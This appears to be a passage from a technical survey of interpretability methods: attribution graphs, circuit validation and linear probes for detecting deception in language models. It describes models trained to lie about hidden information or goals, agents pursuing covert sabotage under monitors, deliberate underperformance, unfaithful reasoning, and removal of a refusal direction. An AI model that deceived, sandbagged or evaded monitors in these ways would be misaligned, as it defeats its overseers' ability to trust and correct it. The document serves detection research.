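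A second example is closer to what worries safety researchers. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the prompt said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot easily compute this cosine. Its written reasoning gave the value as 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and changing the user's suggested answer consistently changed the result. With an easy problem, the square root of 64, the model computed 8 whatever the user suggested. Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about the cosine problem before they started, so the case does not show that the method would find such reasoning without one.

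### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they described only a small fraction of the mechanism.

The error terms are one reason, because an error node contributes to later features but nobody can trace where it came from. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. A transcoder is likely to be least accurate on unusual inputs, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual.

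The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. These are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku invented an answer would require knowing why these features were off.

Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out why the model attends to particular tokens. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model then predicted "Sally". For a multiple-choice question with the correct answer B, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which did not explain how the model had picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further to find features that seem to mark the correct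 option. They call their graphs essentially useless for many such prompts.

A July 2025 method from Anthropic partly fills this gap. According to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, it explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds these interactions to the graphs. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of feature contributions, the score splits into one term for every pair of features. In the "Sally" example, one would look for a large term that pairs a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". The drawback is the number of terms, since 235 active features on each side produce about 55,000 for every pair of positions.

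### When the transcoder takes a shortcut

A transcoder can produce the right output through different steps from those the original model uses. Ameisen and colleagues measured this risk by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A long chain of features in a graph is therefore less certain than any single link in it.

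Another study in the Transformer Circuits Thread examined the problem with a network that computes absolute values. Two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, can do this for any number. A transcoder can instead learn a feature that recognises one frequently repeated input and outputs the stored answer. The transcoder will then match the network on that input but misrepresent how the network works. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed remedy called Jacobian matching, which also penalises the transcoder when small changes in the input affect its output differently from the network's.

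Cross-layer transcoders have a further incentive to take shortcuts, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. The researchers, who also describe the work in a post on LessWrong, built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and one neuron in the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Ordinary transcoders recovered both steps.

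This happens because the training penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. Merging two steps into one therefore often incurs a smaller penalty than representing both.

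The researchers found signs of the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. The model has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features for "sell" and related words. The cross-layer graph lacked the general features and suggested that the model had only memorised the text. Suppressing the general features changed "sell" to "selling", and they had a similar effect in an invented licence. This supports the account from the ordinary transcoders, but nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right. They suggest penalising each layer's output separately. A reader who tried this on Qwen3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers.

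### Replications on open models

Several groups have rebuilt the method. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind report in a joint review, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, that graphs for open models such as Gemma-2-2B reproduce many of the original findings, though some parts are missing or impossible to interpret. By then, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally left less of the computation to error terms than ordinary transcoders of the same size. That measure would not detect the shortcuts in the XOR network, because the transcoder there made no errors.

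The replications also raised doubts about how transcoders divide a mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark had earlier found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs for addition show lookup features for particular combinations of digits. The joint review suggests that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into pieces, because training rewards preserving information but not its shape.

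Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to expect some lookup features in the model itself. A neuron or feature that applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs cannot detect a total of 5 in one step. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which totals 5, because both pairs of sums use the same four numbers. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. The interventions on 36 + 59 are evidence that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size separately, but they don't establish that the model itself uses one unit for each combination of digits.

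Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, where Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that favour years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder also contained features that promote larger numbers, and finding them did not require the laborious patching of the original study. But one feature affected the output only when the starting year ended in 11, and another promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. An unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons". Goodfire had chosen the features from a single prompt, so combining several prompts might have given a cleaner result.

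Jacopin found that the choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of model. In one small Qwen3 model, injecting one feature for a rhyme multiplied the target word's probability by 3.5, while injecting a different feature for the same rhyme multiplied it by 33,860. Even after the larger increase, the probability was below 1%, so comparing such experiments requires absolute probabilities as well as ratios.

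### Newer frontier models

No newer frontier model seems to have a published collection of graphs as detailed as the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has continued to use the method, though, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from February 2026, lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods it experimented with in the alignment assessment. Each new model needs its own transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train, and people still do much of the work of reading the graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate the grouping of features, but someone still has to test the resulting explanation on the original model.

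## Deciding whether a proposed circuit is the real mechanism

A circuit, like an attribution graph, is only a hypothesis about the model. Faithfulness alone cannot confirm it, since wrong circuits sometimes did as well as the right one in models with known mechanisms. Anyone judging a circuit in an ordinary language model therefore needs further evidence. The checks below start with the simplest, and each catches a failure that researchers have demonstrated in an experiment:

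1. Repeat the faithfulness test with a different ablation.
2. Keep only the connections in the circuit, and not everything its components send out.
3. Run the search again, and see whether it returns a different circuit that works equally well.
4. Ablate the circuit and measure the effect on unrelated tasks.
5. Try the circuit on other versions of the same task.
6. If the claim concerns a direction in activation space, patch the whole component too.
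7. Swap the explanation's internal variables between inputs, and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

### The choice of ablation

As the compiled models showed, the correct circuit depends on what replaces the activations outside it. In the indirect-object task, if those activations are set to zero, the circuit has to include the components that determine that the next word is a name. Mean ablation and swapped inputs keep that information, so the circuit only needs the components that pick the right name.

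*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task. The published score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads, with each head counted as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. Swapping in activations from other prompts lowered the score, as did treating all positions alike. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because that test comes closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which described the circuit as connections between heads at particular positions.

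A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's average by the model's, which here gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The actual circuit's scores on single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

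The paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method, so their scores are not directly comparable. Anyone judging a circuit should ask for its score under both mean ablation and swapped inputs. If the circuit does well on only one, the claim holds only for that test. A low score under zero ablation alone is weaker evidence against a circuit, because zero ablation can put a model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

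### Components and connections

A circuit diagram often shows connections, but many tests keep or remove whole components. Suppose a circuit includes one connection, from a head to a later head. Testing whole components lets the first head influence everything after it, while testing individual connections lets it influence only the later head directly, as in the diagram.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the difference on a copying task. The model sees five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four together, and ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in each model, which gave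 75 circuits.

They then tested the connections shared by the circuits for all five conditions. In the largest model, these connections alone gave an accuracy of about 12%. When the test also kept these components' other outputs, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. Testing whole components can support a claim about which components matter, but it cannot confirm a diagram of the connections between them.

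### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A statistical model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability and ask whether interpretability tests single out one explanation of a behaviour.

A small network shows how tests of a proposed circuit can fail to identify the real mechanism. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has four hidden neurons, h1 to h4, and outputs 1 when h1 + h2 + h3 − h4 is at least 1.

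| a | b | h1: a and not b | h2: b and not a | h3: a or b | h4: a and b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With h3 and h4 set to zero, the sums are 0, 1, 1, 0, so h1 and h2 can compute XOR by themselves. Setting h1 and h2 to zero instead gives the same sums, so h3 and h4 can too. The two circuits share no hidden neurons and use different logic, yet both are perfectly faithful. As in Wang and colleagues' imagined model with two identical circuits, the completeness test would indicate that each circuit is incomplete.

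Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, many different subnetworks computed XOR perfectly. Even for a single subnetwork, several interpretations of its neurons as logic gates were consistent with its activations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first one. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each ranks the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Testing the first circuit for completeness did not reveal the second. With the first circuit removed, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, although 1,193 of the second circuit's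 edges were still in place. The second circuit may depend on the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the model may interfere with it.

Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over when others fail. But some of them may be products of the test, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Chen and colleagues also found a three-edge chain that gets 86.7% of prompts right. It runs from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The chain supplies what the head copies but not the inputs that determine where it attends, so the head should attend equally to every word. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower "John" more and produce the right answer, though the intact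 model probably doesn't work this way.

Zero ablation can't explain all of the variation, though. Chen and colleagues also ran ACDC with swapped inputs and changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run.

Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. In their largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges in circuits for the same frequency band appeared in all three runs. Yet across the five models, circuits did almost exactly as well on another run's data as on their own. Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, so someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

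To check whether the edges that the search had selected for only one band were specific to it, the researchers added them to the shared edges. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 on the others, so the edges were hardly specific. The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped stream at least 94% of the time. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because in two of those models the swap was at the last layer, where the stream may already contain little besides the answer.

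In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. The asymmetry mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. Edges specific to one frequency band again helped with words in the other bands almost as much as with words in their own.

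To check that the test could detect a difference, the researchers also built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised word after another. In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms, though these models are far simpler than a language model. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them return. They would call two circuits different mechanisms only if testing each on the other's inputs showed a difference.

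### Effects on other tasks

A circuit can also be necessary for a task because it is necessary for almost every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLP layers. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. They also repeated the study with single neurons.

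| Units and scoring method | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, and for most tasks ablating them did more damage than ablating random components of the same kinds. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage, which tests on a single task would have missed. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of these were entire MLP layers. This is not very surprising, because an MLP layer contributes to so many computations, but it means we learn little about a task from finding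 an MLP layer in its circuit.

Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts, so they describe how the model handled one prompt better than how it does the task. Sparse autoencoder features gave similar results in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them. Changing the scoring method also changed the circuits more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

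Addition was the one clear exception. Ablating the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A component-level circuit can therefore contain parts specific to its task, but identifying them requires a comparison with other tasks.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Most searches average their scores over a set of prompts and return one circuit, even if the model handles some of the prompts differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding, to test the effect. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept 5% of the edges.

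| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of the mixed circuit's edges, about 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. Its high score does not show that it combines two mechanisms.

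A circuit found on one version of a task may not work on another. Researchers made 32 versions of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences or by asking about a different box. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on others. Of the 136 pairs of versions compared, 43 had circuits that each worked on the other version, 86 had only one circuit that did, and 7 had none. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other version are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When only one of the two circuits does, one mechanism may include the other.

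Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before searching. Their method scores every edge on each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and finds a circuit for each group. In the mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the versions in the seven pairs that had failed both ways. For the other pairs, it did not consistently give clearer results than random sorting, so the groups are best treated as hypotheses to test.

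### Directions that the model does not normally use

Some claims are about one direction in a component's activations. To patch a direction v of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, researchers change only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) · v

Here act_B is the activation on prompt B, and p_A and p_B measure how far the activations on A and B extend along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route the model was not using.

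Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and only the second affects later layers. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, so the prompts differ only in the number that has no effect. Patching the whole activation from A into B gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged because the second number is still 0. Patching only along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 gives a different result. If p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations onto v, then p_A − p_B is √2, and the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). This changes the second number and therefore the output. Someone who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the model stores the difference between the prompts along v. Checking for unusually large activations would not reveal the mistake, because the patched activation has the same length as the originals.

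Makelov and colleagues found such a direction for the indirect-object task in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the circuit. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. The effect could also explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

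Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. One can also describe the example using two directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both directions carry the difference between the prompts, and their effects on the output cancel. Under this description, the patch isolates one of two real effects. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

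Their own results also show that comparing the two patches is not enough to decide whether a direction is part of the real mechanism. Patching along another direction, in the residual stream, also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, yet further experiments confirmed that direction's role. A large gap between the two effects is therefore a reason to investigate further. One way is to remove the part of v that later layers cannot read and patch along what is left. In the example, that leaves (0, 1), along which the two prompts do not differ, so the effect disappears.

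### Swapping the variables in an explanation

Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, sets a stricter standard than faithfulness. The explanation must be an algorithm, and researchers must specify where the network stores each of the algorithm's internal variables. To test the explanation, they replace the activations said to store one variable with those from a different input, then check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm gives when the same variable is swapped. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce a match.

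In the XOR network, one possible explanation is that h1 and h2 detect the two ways exactly one input can be 1, and that the network outputs 1 if either is active. If we run the network on a = 1 and b = 0, but take h1 from a run on a = 0 and b = 0, then h1 and h2 are both 0 and the explanation predicts an output of 0. But h3 is still 1, so the sum is 1 and the network outputs 1. The explanation fails, although its circuit was perfectly faithful. An explanation based only on h3 and h4 fails in the same way, because h1 and h2 can also keep the sum high, while one that includes all four neurons passes.

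Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a proposed circuit by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the proposal is right. For example, if the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on only the repeated name and its position, then replacing their output with what they produce on another sentence with the same repeated name in the same position should not hurt the model's performance. The full method makes separate replacements along each path from input to output, which is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

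Even perfect results on such tests don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried two different algorithms as explanations of their trained XOR network, and each achieved an interchange intervention accuracy of 1 in several places. The search for where a variable is stored can also go wrong. Distributed alignment search, which learns the directions from examples, found Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction. A learned direction with a high score therefore needs the same further checks as any other patch.

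### Claims that do not need a unique circuit

Evidence that a component controls a behaviour remains valid even if other circuits could produce the same behaviour. If activating "California" features makes a model answer "Sacramento", those features can control the answer, whatever else is involved. A prediction about an intervention's effect also holds, at least for the kinds of prompts researchers have tested. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations may only need to support this kind of prediction and control. Chen and colleagues similarly regard a circuit as one valid account among many.

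A claim that the circuit is the *only* way the model can produce the behaviour needs more evidence. This matters for safety, because someone who ablates a circuit for a harmful behaviour and declares the model safe is assuming that no other circuit can take over. To support that assumption, they would have to ablate the circuit, search for another on a wide range of prompts, and find none. They would also have to show that the same search finds the second circuit in a network known to have two.

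## Reading a safety-relevant property with a trained probe

A circuit explains how a model produces one behaviour. Safety researchers often want something simpler, an alarm that goes off when a model deceives a user or helps with an attack, whatever mechanism it uses. They usually build one by training a probe on the model's activations. For the alarm to be trustworthy, four things should be true:

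1. The model represents the property in its activations.
2. Researchers know a layer and a token position where they can read it.
3. The model uses this representation when it produces the behaviour.
4. The representation stays the same in settings unlike those the researchers studied.

The work on neurons and circuits supports the first two for concrete properties, such as which animal is in a picture or which state a city is in. It also supports the third in some cases, since activating "California" features made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento". The fourth has the least support. In Rai and colleagues' study, a circuit that worked on questions about the first object in a list mostly failed on questions about the eighth. None of these experiments concerned deception, which is much harder to label than a mention of Texas.

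An alarm can work without the third condition if the representation happens to accompany the behaviour. But the behaviour might then also occur without the representation, and the alarm would miss it.

### How researchers train and test a linear probe

Researchers first define the property, which determines what counts as an error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, chose to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false. A true but misleading statement can be strategic deception without being a knowing falsehood.

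The next step is to collect examples with and without the property that are otherwise as similar as possible. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a dataset of harmful and harmless requests. They noticed that only the harmless ones contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

Researchers then try several layers and token positions and keep a combination that works well on held-out examples. When probing Gemma 2 9B for harmful requests, the Google DeepMind researchers got the most reliable results at layer 20. Applying the probe only to the marker at the end of the user's turn worked about as well as taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole request at that marker.

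A linear probe converts the activation x into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If ℓ_i is 1 when example *i* has the property and 0 when it does not, training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ_i [ℓ_i · log p_i + (1 − ℓ_i) · log(1 − p_i)]

The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score w · x measures how far the activation x extends along it. To score a whole response, researchers often average w · x over its tokens.

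Researchers then run the probe on ordinary traffic and set a threshold that only a small share of responses exceed, such as 1%. The probe's recall is the share of deceptive responses that score above this threshold. Many studies also report the AUROC, the same AUC measure used to grade circuit finders. Here it is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. The AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so a probe with a good AUROC can still miss many deceptive responses at the chosen threshold. Researchers then need to test the probe on data unlike its training examples, such as lies that the model tells without being instructed to.

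A probe's accuracy is still only correlational evidence, so researchers often follow it with an intervention, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, they can remove the direction by replacing x with

x − (x · ŵ) ŵ

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues as a good example. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from several open models, which then stopped refusing harmful requests while their general abilities stayed close to normal.

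Even an excellent probe can fail this last test. Suppose an activation consists of the two numbers s + n and n, where s is 1 for a lie and −1 for the truth, and n depends on the topic. The probe w = (1, −1) recovers s exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. But a lie and a truth on the same topic differ only in the first number. Adding w to the activation also changes the second number, so it changes the topic as well as s. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a gap in practice between detecting deception and controlling it. A probe can therefore still be a useful detector when the intervention fails, but the third condition remains unsupported.

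### A deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Most later studies use these probes for comparison. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the method at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *Did you lie?* (2026).

The main training set, Instructed-Pairs, combines simple facts with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut off the end of each fact, so that the model could still have completed it truthfully or falsely, and trained the probe on the last five tokens that remained. The probe therefore had no false statement to recognise, but it could still succeed by recognising that the model had been told to deceive.

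They tested the probes on different material. In the Roleplaying dataset, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, such as an injured athlete who tells the coach that his ankle is fine. In another test, the model could conceal insider trading without being told to lie. They averaged the score over all tokens of the response and chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and answers. According to Cooney and colleagues, the reported recall was at least 96% at that false-alarm rate.

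They could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code pooled the token scores from all the ordinary responses and took the 99th percentile. According to the paper, it should have first averaged the token scores within each response, then found the level that 1% of responses exceeded. With this correction, recall on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop means the corrected threshold was higher, so the original threshold would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that recall could change greatly with small choices, such as which layer to read.

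### Deception or something that accompanies it

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also acknowledged that their probes might respond to the topic of deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested this by giving two of the original probes text that contained falsehoods but deceived nobody. In one test, the model played an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In another, it played a game called Wrong Answers Only.

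Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of responses in these two tests, and of sarcastic responses too. When the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, the probes flagged fewer than 36% of its responses. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, the probe trained on Roleplaying flagged 96% of responses and the one trained on Instructed-Pairs flagged 4%.

A probe that detected deceptive intent would not have fired in any of these cases, and one that detected false content would have fired as strongly on a translated lie as on a recited one. The probes seem to respond to some mixture of falsehood, tone and role-play, and the mixture depends on the training data. The results cover only these two probes, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues do not claim that others would fail in the same way.

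Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and training a probe for it. Someone who doesn't know which kind to expect could run several probes, but the false alarms would add up. Ten probes that each flag a different 1% of honest responses would together flag 10%.

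The information needed for a more general probe may already be in the activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) broke activations down into principal components. Using only 8 to 15 well-chosen components, a probe trained on one dataset did nearly as well on a second dataset as a probe trained on the second dataset itself. The search for these components used labels from the second dataset, and a developer would not have such labels for a new kind of deception. Choosing the components with the largest probe weights did not help, but a language model could pick out promising components by interpreting them.

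All such tests depend on correct labels, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may simply be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that a statement labelled as a lie is sincere.

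### Models trained to hide something

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models to hide information that their written reasoning showed they had. One kind of model assumes that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that it should use feminine forms and does so. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny knowing it, and then does so. On new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, models built on one base model behaved as intended in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%, which suggests that the models had learned more than a fixed denial.

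The researchers compared these models with ones that had been prompted to lie about trivia. The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
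| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe is almost useless as an alarm on the trained models, yet it scores a lie higher than an honest answer 75% of the time. The failure is therefore partly due to the threshold, which came from ordinary text and doesn't suit these conversations. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

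To find out whether the training had caused the drop, they also prompted untrained models with the instructions about the user's gender. The first probe still did little better than chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had weakened the signal this probe relied on. Both results count against the fourth condition. By contrast, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better at detecting prompted lies about trivia in more capable models.

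### More data and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, got much better results in October 2026 after training on a larger and more varied dataset. It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. In nearly all of them, the transcript itself shows that a statement is false, for example because an assistant misreports what a tool returned. About three quarters end with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by an honest or dishonest answer.

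When they used a probe, they filled in the model's answer to the follow-up question themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtracted one probe score from the other. This removes whatever the topic or style of the conversation adds to both scores. They compared two kinds of probe: averages of linear probes from several layers, and more complex designs, including a small transformer that takes input from six layers and many tokens together.

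They first tested the probes on AI agents that had been told to pursue a hidden task alongside their ordinary work. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, a language model that read only the agent's actions. On the second set, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, so all the detectors would probably do somewhat worse in use.

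In these scenarios, the agent's prompt instructs it to pursue a hidden task, and a probe could in principle detect that instruction rather than the sabotage itself. The scoring partly guards against this by counting the steps before the agent began the hidden task as harmless. The instruction was already in the prompt during those steps, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have wrongly flagged them.

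The more surprising results came from lies that cannot be detected from the text alone. Two models used similar words to deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. The transformer probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with different hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the AUROC was above 0.9 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe had reached a median of 0.75 on their models. These results are not strictly comparable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only examples where the label matched the verdict of a monitor that read the model's reasoning.

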